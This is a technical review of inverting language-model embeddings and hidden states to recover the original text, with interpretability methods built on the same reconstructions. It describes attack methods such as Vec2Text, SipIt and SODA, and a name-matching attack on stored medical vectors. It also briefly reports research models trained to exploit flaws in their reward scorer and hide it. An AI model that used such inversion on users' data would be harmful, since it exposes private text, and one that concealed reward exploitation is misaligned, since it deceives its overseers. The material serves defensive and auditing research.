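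An autoencoder could in principle reach such scores without learning anything about language. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, so each number in the vector could store one token from a vocabulary of 8,000. This scheme would work equally well on random tokens. To test for it, Badger gave trained autoencoders sequences of random tokens. Their loss rose above the 9.5 nats of an untrained model, so they must be relying on the regularities of language.

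Badger also trained an autoencoder on random tokens from the start, and its loss hardly fell, but the same architecture reached a loss of about 1.5 nats on web text. A random sequence of 512 tokens contains about 6,600 bits, and this model's vector could hold 16,384 bits, so the training failed to use the available space.

### Texts packed into an input vector

Optimising a vector directly shows more clearly how much it can hold than training an encoder to produce one does. Kuratov and colleagues optimised a single input vector of 2,048 numbers, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from it. Badger's decoder recovered about 5% of texts that long from a Llama model of similar size.

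The limit in these experiments depends on how unpredictable the text is, not on its length. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much the vector reduced the model's total cross-entropy on a text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was about 4,900 bits on books and 4,500 on random words, although the books could be twice as long. These reductions are around 7% of the vector's raw capacity, but more than twice the entropy of a 512-token web text.

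Their maximum of 1,568 tokens depends on counting a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens under teacher forcing. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and then let the model generate the text by itself. Average accuracy fell from 99.96% to about 40%, because a single early mistake can cause errors in everything after it. They then added one token at a time and required a perfect reconstruction at each step, which gave an average of 1,438 tokens.

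Changing the search can raise these limits. When Tarasov and colleagues restricted the search to fewer dimensions, the average for a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, rose from 335 to 957 tokens. The published figures are therefore lower bounds on how much a vector can hold.

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, found the same effect in English and Spanish. Llama 3.1 8B exactly reproduced every text they tried, up to about 240 tokens, each from a single optimised vector.

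In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) tested whether a frozen model could produce a whole text in one pass, as Badger's parallel decoder does. When they repeated one optimised vector at every position, Llama-3.2-1B got 45% of tokens right on two-token texts and 1% on 256-token texts. When they used one vector at the first position and copies of a second vector at the rest, it reconstructed 256 tokens almost perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 724 tokens this way.

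They suggest that the two vectors play different roles, and they found that many texts can share one of them. Using only one vector probably fails because, as described earlier, a transformer given the same vector at every position predicts the same token at every position. With two different vectors, the balance between them can vary by position. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how much one vector can hold.

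These results show that suitable vectors exist, but not that a language model produces them. The search uses the target text to adjust the vector over many steps until one particular model reproduces that text. An encoder computes its vector in a single pass, and a causal model isn't trained to produce a vector that another network can decode. The optimised vector also enters at the bottom of the model, so every layer can help turn it into text. A final-token embedding comes out at the top, in a form suited to choosing the next token.

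Optimised vectors may not represent the text in a way the model can use for other tasks. When Tarasov and colleagues placed one in front of the original text, the model did worse on multiple-choice questions and almost lost its ability to generate answers. They conclude that the vector steers the model into reproducing the text instead of storing its meaning. Mezentsev and Oseledets are more hopeful that an encoder could learn to produce such vectors, because the different vectors they found for one text form a connected region.

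### Adding a copying objective

If the training objective limits recovery, changing it should make more of the text recoverable without enlarging the vector. Badger tested this by training memory models to copy text as well as predict it. The model encodes 512 tokens as two vectors and then reproduces them. In the normal version of the task, it also sees the true earlier tokens of the copy, while in the harder version it has only the vectors.

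| Training | Next-token accuracy | Copy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Prediction and copying | 42.1% | 86.1% |
| Prediction and copying from the vectors alone | 41.5% | 50.6% |

Without the copying objective, the model copies text about as well as it predicts new text, so the vectors barely help. Adding the objective nearly doubles copy accuracy and lowers prediction accuracy by about one percentage point. The 86.1% copy accuracy overstates how much text the vectors supply, because the model can predict many tokens from the earlier part of the copy. In the last row, where it can't do this, the model still gets about half the tokens right, or roughly 130 from each vector.

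The model trained only on prediction had not been trained to copy, so its decoder might have caused the poor copying. To check, Badger froze an encoder trained on prediction and trained a new decoder to copy from its vectors. The improvement over a model without vectors was minimal. When the tokens of the copy were hidden, the decoder couldn't learn the task.

### Do information-poor vectors explain failures in search?

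Many search systems store one vector per document and return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that good embedding models fail on a simple test called LIMIT. Its documents list things people like, and its queries ask who likes a particular thing, such as apples. Exactly two documents answer each query.

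Weller and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the vectors. Suppose a system has n documents and must be able to return any set of k of them, with scores at least 2γ above those of all other documents. Each set then needs its own query vector, and these vectors must lie a minimum distance apart. Only a limited number fit into d dimensions:

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Each answer in LIMIT is a pair of documents from a pool of 46, so there are 1,035 possible pairs. With γ = 0.1, the formula requires only three dimensions. Weller and colleagues also optimised vectors directly, and the curve they fitted to the results implies about 12 dimensions for 46 documents. Neither figure accounts for the other 50,000 or so documents in the collection, but embedding models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

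Badger suggests instead that the vectors contain too little of the text. The argument is that to find any one item in a list, a system needs almost the whole list, and randomly chosen items are hard to compress. This fits the autoencoders' failure on random tokens and Badger's finding that retrieval training left little readable text in the vectors of a good autoencoder. But Badger didn't measure inversion and search accuracy on the same model. Search also requires less information than Badger assumes, because a vector could record which items are in a list without preserving their order or wording.

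Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, offer a third explanation, that the difficulty lies in learning to encode queries. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best possible query vector for each question. On nearly every task, these query vectors found at least 95% of the right documents, so the size of the vectors wasn't the obstacle. Trained query encoders did far worse. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones.

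Their result counts against Weller's explanation for LIMIT but not against Badger's. Even random document vectors would pass the test with optimised queries, because in hundreds of dimensions the sum of two random vectors is much closer to both of them than to any of 50,000 others. Passing therefore shows that the documents have distinguishable vectors, but not that a vector encodes whether its document mentions apples. If the vectors don't encode this, no query encoder could reliably answer a new question about apples.

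A model that keeps one vector per token found 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT queries. Both remaining explanations predict this, since such a model preserves more detail and can match words in the query directly with words in the document. Researchers could separate the two by training a probe to detect from a document's single vector whether the document mentions a given item, then testing the probe on new documents. If it succeeded, missing information would no longer explain the failure on LIMIT.

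Vector size may still limit performance on other search tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) construct tasks on which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while several vectors per document need only polynomial size. However, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that good retrieval doesn't require a high dimension.

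## What else can be tried when one pass recovers too little

A decoder that writes its output in one pass recovers about half of a 16-token passage from a final-token embedding, and much less of a longer text. Other methods recover more, but most need something extra, such as the encoder's weights, its vectors at every position, or permission to run new texts through it.

One option is to have the decoder revise its own output, which needs no extra access. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a decoder that fills in masked tokens over several passes, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. This could prevent a parallel decoder's errors, such as "New Angeles". The reported accuracy is 81% for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a version of Qwen3 0.6B trained further for search. Badger's decoder recovered 36% of the tokens in 16-token texts from the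 original Qwen3 0.6B, but the two figures may not be comparable. Decoders that fill in masked tokens train with some of the true tokens visible, and if the 81% was measured on that task, it partly reflects those tokens rather than the vector.

### Guessing, embedding the guess and correcting it

Vec2Text needs to query the encoder, either by running an open model or by calling a commercial service. It uses two trained networks:

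1. The first network turns the target vector e into pseudo-tokens and writes a guess x.
2. The encoder embeds the guess, which gives E(x).
3. The second network, the corrector, receives e, E(x), the difference e − E(x) and the guess itself, and writes a new guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the new vector stops getting closer to e.

Each query shows how far the latest guess is from the target and in which direction, information that a single-pass decoder doesn't get. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* reports 92% exact recovery of 32-token texts from repeatedly querying and revising the guess, but poor results from the first guess alone.

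In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes applied Vec2Text to two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral AI's mistral-embed, and to the older GTR-base. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category. The table shows the share of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
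|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates are far below 92%, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept one guess at a time, while the 2023 result depended on keeping several guesses. GTR-base, the only one of the three models that the 2023 study also inverted, has the lowest rate in every row.

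The rate for health-related instructions may be high because many of them probably begin with a stock phrase such as "What are the symptoms of", which leaves little more than the name of a disease to recover from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run a control with shuffled vectors, which would show how much of the text the networks can produce without the right vector.

Exact match also misses some serious leaks. In one example, the reconstruction of a sentence about a novel's publication has the right year, city and publisher, but counts as a failure because it puts the city at the end.

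Training the two networks for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each stolen vector. Once they were trained, recovering a text took about four seconds on one GPU.

### Why correction fails on final-token embeddings

When Zhao and colleagues trained Vec2Text on final-token embeddings, the corrector did not improve the results, and it changed little in their examples. Given the vector for the passage about Phil LaMarr, the first network produced text about an actor called David A. Smith, born on 16 December 1964. After 50 corrections, the text was still about David A. Smith, but his birthday had changed to 24 August. For a passage about films submitted to the Academy Awards, the corrector left the first guess unchanged.

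A poor first guess can't be the whole explanation, because the loop also started from poor guesses in 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that final-token embeddings guide the corrector poorly, which is plausible because they are produced differently from search embeddings. Embedding models for search learn to give similar texts similar vectors, so replacing a wrong word in the guess with the right one should move the guess's vector towards the target.

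A causal model has no such training. Its final vector is used to predict the next token, so changing a name near the start of a text may barely affect it, while changing the last word may alter it completely. The difference e − E(x) would then mostly reflect how the two texts end. One could test this by replacing the words of a text one at a time and measuring whether the distance between the vectors grows steadily. If it does for search embeddings but not for final-token embeddings, the explanation is probably right.

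The two systems differ more on text unlike their training data. Zhao and colleagues trained both on Wikipedia alone, then tested them on the one-sentence medical notes. With Mistral vectors, Rep2Text scored 0.37 on ROUGE-1, against 0.14 for Vec2Text's first guess and 0.13 after 50 corrections. Its topic score was 0.64, against 0.21 for Vec2Text's first guess. With Llama vectors, the corresponding ROUGE-1 scores were similar, at 0.34, 0.13 and 0.12. Rep2Text's output still contained some invented details, including an implausible body mass index.

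Rep2Text's decoder is also far larger than Vec2Text's. Zhao and colleagues argue that size is unlikely to explain the gap, because Rep2Text with a smaller, 3-billion-weight decoder did no worse on Wikipedia passages. But that decoder is still about 14 times the size of a Vec2Text network, and the test didn't use medical text, where a larger model's broader knowledge should help more.

Two other differences favour Rep2Text. Its decoder stays frozen, so it keeps whatever it learned about medical writing, whereas Vec2Text normally trains all the weights of its networks, here for ten passes through Wikipedia text. Also, Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the one-sentence notes, which may be easier for Rep2Text's decoder to produce because it is Qwen-2.5-14B, a model from the same family. Running Rep2Text with a small decoder from another family would show how much of its advantage comes from the adapter.

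### Methods that need few training pairs or none

A trained decoder needs many pairs of texts and vectors. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that the attack by Li and colleagues needs 100,000 pairs and Vec2Text needs one to five million. ALGEN first trains a decoder on vectors from an encoder that the attacker owns, then fits a linear map from the target encoder's vectors to the attacker's. It reaches its best results with about 1,000 samples for fitting the map.

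*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses no leaked pairs and trains no decoder in advance, but it does need to query the encoder. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), a language model proposes sentences, and the method scores them with a linear map between the two vector spaces, which it fits as the search goes on. The same paper compares several such methods and notes that all of them require either access to the encoder or leaked pairs.

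These methods are useful against a closed commercial encoder, where each pair of text and embedding has to come from a query or a leak. They offer little to someone inverting an open language model, who can produce millions of pairs by running it. A linear map between two encoders may also lose details that a decoder trained directly on the target's vectors could use.

### Matching one token at a time

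Exact recovery becomes possible with the model's weights and its vectors at every position. SipIt, the algorithm from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, recovers the text this way, one token at a time.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only a, b and c, and the hidden text is "a b". SipIt runs a, b and c through the model as one-token texts and compares the results with the first leaked vector. Only a matches. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the results with the second leaked vector. Only "a b" matches. This takes at most six tries. If only the second vector had leaked, there would be nine two-token texts to check, and each additional token in the hidden text would triple that number.

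Real vocabularies are much larger, so SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 texts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors in an average of 28 seconds per text. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. Ten of the texts were random sequences of tokens, so SipIt doesn't depend on the text being predictable. With Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered all 50 ten-token texts, trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

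SipIt still finds the right token when a leaked vector contains an error, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the vectors of the two closest candidates.

Słowikowski and Majewski also work through the text from left to right. For each position, they start with an arbitrary input vector rather than a real token and adjust it until the model's output matches the leaked vector. Then they test the real tokens closest to the result. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, this recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Allowing 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps raised the rate to 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, their best setting recovered 96% at about 31 seconds per token, while SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token.

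Most of their errors involve common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, while names and technical terms usually come back correctly. Trained decoders, by contrast, can guess common words but often get names wrong. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the errors on common tokens to the similarity of their input vectors, which means a slight error can lead to the wrong token. However, they don't divide the error counts by how often each token occurs, so common tokens may account for so many errors partly because they appear so often.

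Their method also lets them detect failures. When they run the recovered tokens through the model, a correct text reproduces the leaked vectors almost perfectly, while a wrong one gives a total error about ten billion times larger. Anyone with the weights can check a reconstruction from a single vector the same way. Running a Rep2Text output through the encoder would show whether it is exact, but not which words are wrong.

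An attacker who has the vectors at every position can also recover long texts. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) used a Llama-3 model's weights to recover a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer, with a token F1 of 87 out of 100. Their trained decoder, which used the vectors at all positions but not the weights, reached 82 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Rep2Text, also a trained decoder, has a ROUGE-1 of only 0.30 on 256-token passages. The texts and measures differ, but much of this gap probably exists because Rep2Text has one vector per text instead of one per token.

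### Exact recovery from the last vector alone

SipIt can't work from the last vector alone, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, come closest to supplying one. Their algorithm, SODA, takes a model's scores for every possible next token at one position. Anyone with the weights and the last-layer vector can compute these scores and run SODA.

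SODA searches for all the input tokens at once. It represents each unknown token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and adjusts the weights until the model produces the right scores. During the search, it repeatedly picks the token with the largest weight at each position and checks whether that text gives an exact match. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from random weights. The table shows the share of random token sequences that SODA recovered exactly.

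| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

Averaged over lengths from one to ten tokens, SODA recovered 79.5% of the sequences from TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The next-best search method recovered 19.7%, and a trained decoder 3.9%. The tokens were random, which put the decoder at a disadvantage because the language patterns it had learned don't help predict them.

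Model size affects recovery less than text length does. GPT-2 XL is about 18 times as large as GPT-2 Small but no harder to invert. The Qwen model is harder to invert, perhaps because its vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's.

Ordinary language is easier to recover than random tokens. On texts of one to ten tokens, SODA recovered 88% of Reddit comments and 96% of children's stories from TinyStories-33M. The figure for stories rose to 98% when the search also favoured fluent text. With repeated restarts, SODA recovered some texts of up to 17 tokens. But it recovered none of the 15- to 24-token texts containing personal details and got 2.6% of their tokens right.

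SODA also requires the length of the text, so an attacker who doesn't know it may have to repeat the search for each possible length. Searching for one text with the Qwen model can take about 25 minutes. The search might go faster if it started from a trained decoder's reconstruction instead of treating every token as equally likely, but neither Skapars and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tried this.

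No published method seems to recover an ordinary paragraph exactly from its last vector. *LLM-Attack Suite* (October 2026) compares several ways to recover text from a model's hidden states, but its attacks on those states, including SipIt, read one vector per token. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026) uses a single final hidden state, from Llama 3.2 1B. Its decoder, trained on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and vectors, is meant to recover the prompt's meaning rather than its exact words.

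### What this means for storing and sharing vectors

The table compares the main methods by the access they need. Each method works from one vector per text, except where the table lists every position.

| Method | Access needed besides the vector | Text length | Best reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep2Text | Training pairs | 8 to 256 tokens | ROUGE-1 of 0.64 at 16 tokens |
| Vec2Text on final-token embeddings | Training pairs, queries | Up to 32 tokens | ROUGE-1 of 0.38 |
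| Vec2Text on search embeddings | Training pairs, queries | 32 tokens | 92% exact |
| SODA | Weights, length of the text | Up to 17 tokens | 98% exact on stories of 1 to 10 tokens |
| Dong and colleagues, trained decoder | Vectors at every position, training pairs | About 1,000 tokens | Token F1 of 82 out of 100 |
| Dong and colleagues, search | Vectors at every position, weights | 4,112 tokens | Token F1 of 87 out of 100 |
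| Słowikowski and Majewski | Vectors at every position, weights | 10 tokens | 97.5% exact |
| SipIt | Vectors at every position, weights | 10 to 20 tokens | 100% exact |

Anyone who stores or shares vectors at every position should protect them as carefully as the text itself. This applies to systems that run a model's first layers on the user's device and send the hidden states to a server. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating hidden states as being as sensitive as the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* argues that data-protection rules for prompts should also cover the hidden states computed from them. The evidence supports both views for vectors at every position, especially when the model's weights are public.

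An attacker can recover less from a single final-token embedding than from several vectors of the same text. With current methods, the attacker can often recover a very short text exactly, but usually gets the subject and some of the wording of a longer one, with names and numbers that may be wrong. A system that needs only one vector per text can therefore reduce its risk by deleting the others.

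A stored vector can identify someone even when the decoder reconstructs the text poorly. Suppose the vector comes from a standard letter in which only the patient's name is unknown, and the attacker has a list of 10,000 patients. With access to the model, the attacker can put each name into the letter, run all 10,000 versions and see which one produces the stored vector. This requires no decoder, and the length of the letter hardly matters. Elaasar and Lopes advise setting access controls and retention periods according to the sensitivity of the original text. Limiting retention is particularly useful because a stolen vector can be attacked with methods developed later.

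Altering the vectors is a less certain protection. Dong and colleagues tested four defences, including rounding and added noise, and found that none stopped their trained decoder without badly damaging the model's usefulness. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a network to remove noise from embeddings before decoding them, so a test of added noise should include an attacker who does the same. Keeping the encoder's identity secret may not help much either. Raelijohn and colleagues sent queries to a search system and could tell from the documents it returned which of several known embedding models it used.

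## Using reconstructions to interpret a model

An attacker wants a reconstruction to match the original text, but someone studying the encoder can also learn from the errors, because they show where the decoder filled in text it could not recover from the embedding.

### What the vector supplied and what the decoder filled in

Zhao and colleagues print many Rep2Text reconstructions with errors like these:

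| Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|
| 37th Academy Awards | 80th Academy Awards |
| Rob James (singer) | Mark Jones (singer) |
| List of shipwrecks in September 1842 | List of shipwrecks in January 1840 |
| 1825 in Wales | 1840 in Wales |
| 2017 NCAA Division I Softball Tournament | 2018 NCAA Division I Women's Soccer Tournament |
| Tyler, the Creator production discography | Metro Boomin production discography |

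The reconstructions mostly preserve the topic and the form of the phrase but change names and numbers. The topic must come from the vector, because it differs between passages and the decoder has no other information about them. Where the phrase requires a name or a year, the decoder writes a plausible one.

Wrong details can still be informative. The decoder substituted one hip-hop producer for another in the case of Tyler, the Creator and Metro Boomin. For a list of four actors who work in Singapore, it returned four such actors, one of them correct. It returned 1840 for passages with the years 1825, 1842 and 1843, perhaps because the vector indicated a rough period and the decoder produced a common round year.

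Correct details are harder to interpret. The reconstruction of the Phil LaMarr passage has a token F1 of 0.94, but the decoder may have produced his date of birth from its training data rather than from the vector. A researcher could test this by putting a false date in the passage and encoding the passage again. If the decoder returns the false date, that date came from the vector.

Repeated sampling can help show whether a detail comes from the vector or the decoder. Suppose a researcher draws 100 reconstructions from the Rob James vector, and nearly all contain "singer" while the names vary. The vector then probably specifies the profession but not the name, at least for this decoder. But a detail that stays the same could also come from the decoder, as "1840" may, so the researcher also needs to sample from other vectors and check that the detail changes with them.

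Another test is to swap decoders. On the Academy Awards passage, Vec2Text wrote "59th" where Rep2Text wrote "80th". Both recovered the Academy Awards, but neither recovered the number. Agreement between decoders is weaker evidence if they trained on similar text, as these two did, because they may make the same guess.

### Sampling many inputs with InversionView

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, look for many inputs that give nearly the same vector and read off what they have in common. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" give almost the same vector, but sentences about other people don't, the vector encodes that the subject is John and little else. For a vector z, they define the set

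B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here f(x) is the vector the model computes for input x, D is a distance measure, and ε is a threshold the researcher chooses.

They find members of this set in three steps:

1. They train a decoder to recover inputs from vectors, as in ordinary inversion.
2. They sample many inputs from it, adding noise to the vector and raising the sampling temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more common).
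3. They run every sample through the original model and check whether its vector is within the threshold.

The third step ensures that every accepted input gives a similar vector, but not that the samples are representative. If the decoder never produces some kind of input that belongs in the set, the vector will seem to contain more information than it does. Huang and colleagues checked for this in one experiment by enumerating inputs.

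The clearest example is a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the correct output is 8, the number of times the target letter "v" appears before the bar. In the first layer, the vector at the target letter after the bar encodes both the letter and its count. In the second layer, the model copies the count to the colon. When the target letter was "g", the samples that matched the colon's vector had the right count, but many had "c" or "m" as the target letter. The colon's vector had largely lost the letter's identity, which was no longer needed to output the count.

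A single best reconstruction wouldn't show that the letter hardly affects the vector, because it has to contain some letter, and neither a right nor a wrong one would indicate how little the letter affects the vector.

The result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of zero, the set would usually contain only the original input, because different texts almost always give different vectors. Huang and colleagues adjust the threshold until the samples share a clear property, so the method is better at suggesting what a vector encodes than at measuring how much it encodes.

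The same idea could help explain the Rob James error. A researcher could encode the page with the name changed to Mark Jones, then with "singer" changed to "footballer", and compare how far each change moves the vector. If changing the name moves it much less, the vector contains little information about the name. If both changes move it equally far, the error more likely comes from the decoder.

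### From reconstructions to descriptions

Other methods train a language model to describe a vector in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train one to answer questions about another model's hidden states, such as "What is the secret word?" Part of its training is inversion, in which it receives a token's vector and learns to predict the text before that token. They report that these oracles match or beat the best earlier methods on tests of uncovering what a model has learned.

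Inversion training can also interfere with question answering. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles on two or three million reconstruction examples before teaching them to answer questions. On one test, these oracles attempted to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

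The main method in that paper, the natural-language autoencoder, reconstructs a vector, whereas inversion reconstructs text. One network writes a description of the vector, and a second turns the description back into a vector. Training brings the new vector closer to the original, while the model under study stays frozen. Because the networks are not trained to reproduce the source text, the description can include anything that helps to identify the vector.

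These descriptions contain the same kinds of errors as Rep2Text's output. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often true than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

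Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports a worse trend in three other model families. As training went on, the descriptions became better at predicting the model's behaviour but added more unsupported details. Chen slowed this growth by training the describing network with a model of the whole range of vectors that fit a description, rather than one that predicts a single vector. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by extending the method, and found that long training can worsen results on some auditing tests.

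*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with Rep2Text, uses a method closer to inversion. It first reconstructs the source text from a final-token vector. A separate frozen model then answers questions using only the reconstruction, so a reader can see what each answer is based on.

Training the decoder takes two stages. The decoder first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. It then generates eight reconstructions of each training text, and each is scored on how well it preserves the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. Further training makes high-scoring reconstructions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. With a small Qwen decoder and vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score for answers rose from 0.39 to 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. The share of highly repetitive outputs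 also rose, from under 2% to 37%.

On one-sentence medical summaries, three earlier methods invented patient names in 87% to 99% of cases, while the new method did so in 10%. Its rate was already 6% before the second stage of training, so the improvement over earlier methods probably comes from reconstructing the text first. The new method recovered only 3% of names, so it mostly leaves them out.

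### Does a description only restate the input?

A researcher who runs a text through a model already has the text, so a description that only restates it doesn't show what the model did with it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests this objection with questions such as which currency a country uses.

The experimenters first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the original text and the question, without any vectors. It answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as a version trained to read the vectors at every position. They then trained an inverter to reconstruct the text from those vectors and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction, which also averaged 64%. Because the input is enough to answer the questions, the benchmark can't be used to tell whether the vector-reading model was merely restating the input.

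In a harder test, the experimenters trained the model under study on biographies of invented people, with invented countries and foods, so that only this model had been trained on those facts. They then asked the describing models about its vectors, and accuracy was zero for every attribute.

They then taught the describing model the same kind of facts about a larger set of people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The version trained to read vectors now averaged 24%, and it averaged 27% when the vectors came from a model that had never learned the facts. Its answers therefore seem to come from its own knowledge or from guessing.

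These results may partly reflect the choice of vectors. A linear probe trained directly on the vectors averaged only 25%, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read from them. The experiments also used only models with about 8 billion weights.

Tests of activation oracles partly answer the objection. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Their oracle could recover the word from this model's vectors, although it had trained only on vectors from the original model, which had no secret word. The word therefore couldn't have come from the oracle's training. This test may have succeeded because a secret that shapes every reply is easier to read than one of many facts about invented people.

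The evidence from natural-language autoencoders is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide doing so. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about the flaws, even when the prompt was generic, such as "What is your hidden goal?", and didn't mention the study. But the network that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of the model, so it may already have contained this information.

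### What needs an intervention

A true description, like an accurate reconstruction, doesn't show that the model uses the information, so some researchers also intervene on the model.

In the counting example, Huang and colleagues inferred from the samples how the model counts, then confirmed it with activation patching, which replaces vectors from one run of a model with vectors from another. They changed one character before the bar, ran the altered input, and copied selected vectors into the original run. The vectors on the path they had inferred accounted for the whole change in the model's answer.

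Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edited descriptions to change a model's answers. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one vector, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did.

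This shows that the edited direction affects the model's choice, but it is weaker evidence that the description is true, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. A phrase that describes a region of vector space incorrectly can still lead the second network to that region, and editing the phrase would still move the vector. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also finds that a reconstructed vector can depend on how a false claim about the source text is worded.

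### What a failed reconstruction leaves open

A reconstruction can show that a vector contains a detail, provided the decoder couldn't have guessed it, but failure to recover a detail doesn't show that it is absent.

A detail missing from a reconstruction may still be in the vector. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* includes an example using medical summaries. After the first stage of training, answers based on the reconstructions gave the patient's sex correctly in 96% of cases. After the second stage, this fell to 70%, the same as for a model that received no information about the patient. The encoder, layer and summaries hadn't changed, so the vectors still contained the information. The decoder had stopped writing it, probably because the second stage's scoring rarely rewarded it.

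Conclusions about layers can also depend on the decoder and the measure. Rep2Text recovers less from Llama-3.1-8B's late layers than from its middle ones, which might suggest that the model discards the input. But *Faithful Activation Verbalization* found that, in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, recovery of both gist and details generally improved with depth, and the last layer gave the best overall result. The studies differ in text length, decoder training and scoring, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

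Comparing the decoder's probabilities is a more sensitive way to test whether a vector contains a particular detail. For the Academy Awards passage, a researcher could replace "37th" with other numbers and check whether the decoder gives "37th" a higher probability with the original passage's vector than with the altered passages' vectors. If it consistently does, the original vector contains information about the number, even though the decoder writes "80th". If it doesn't, a probe trained only to identify the number might still find that information.
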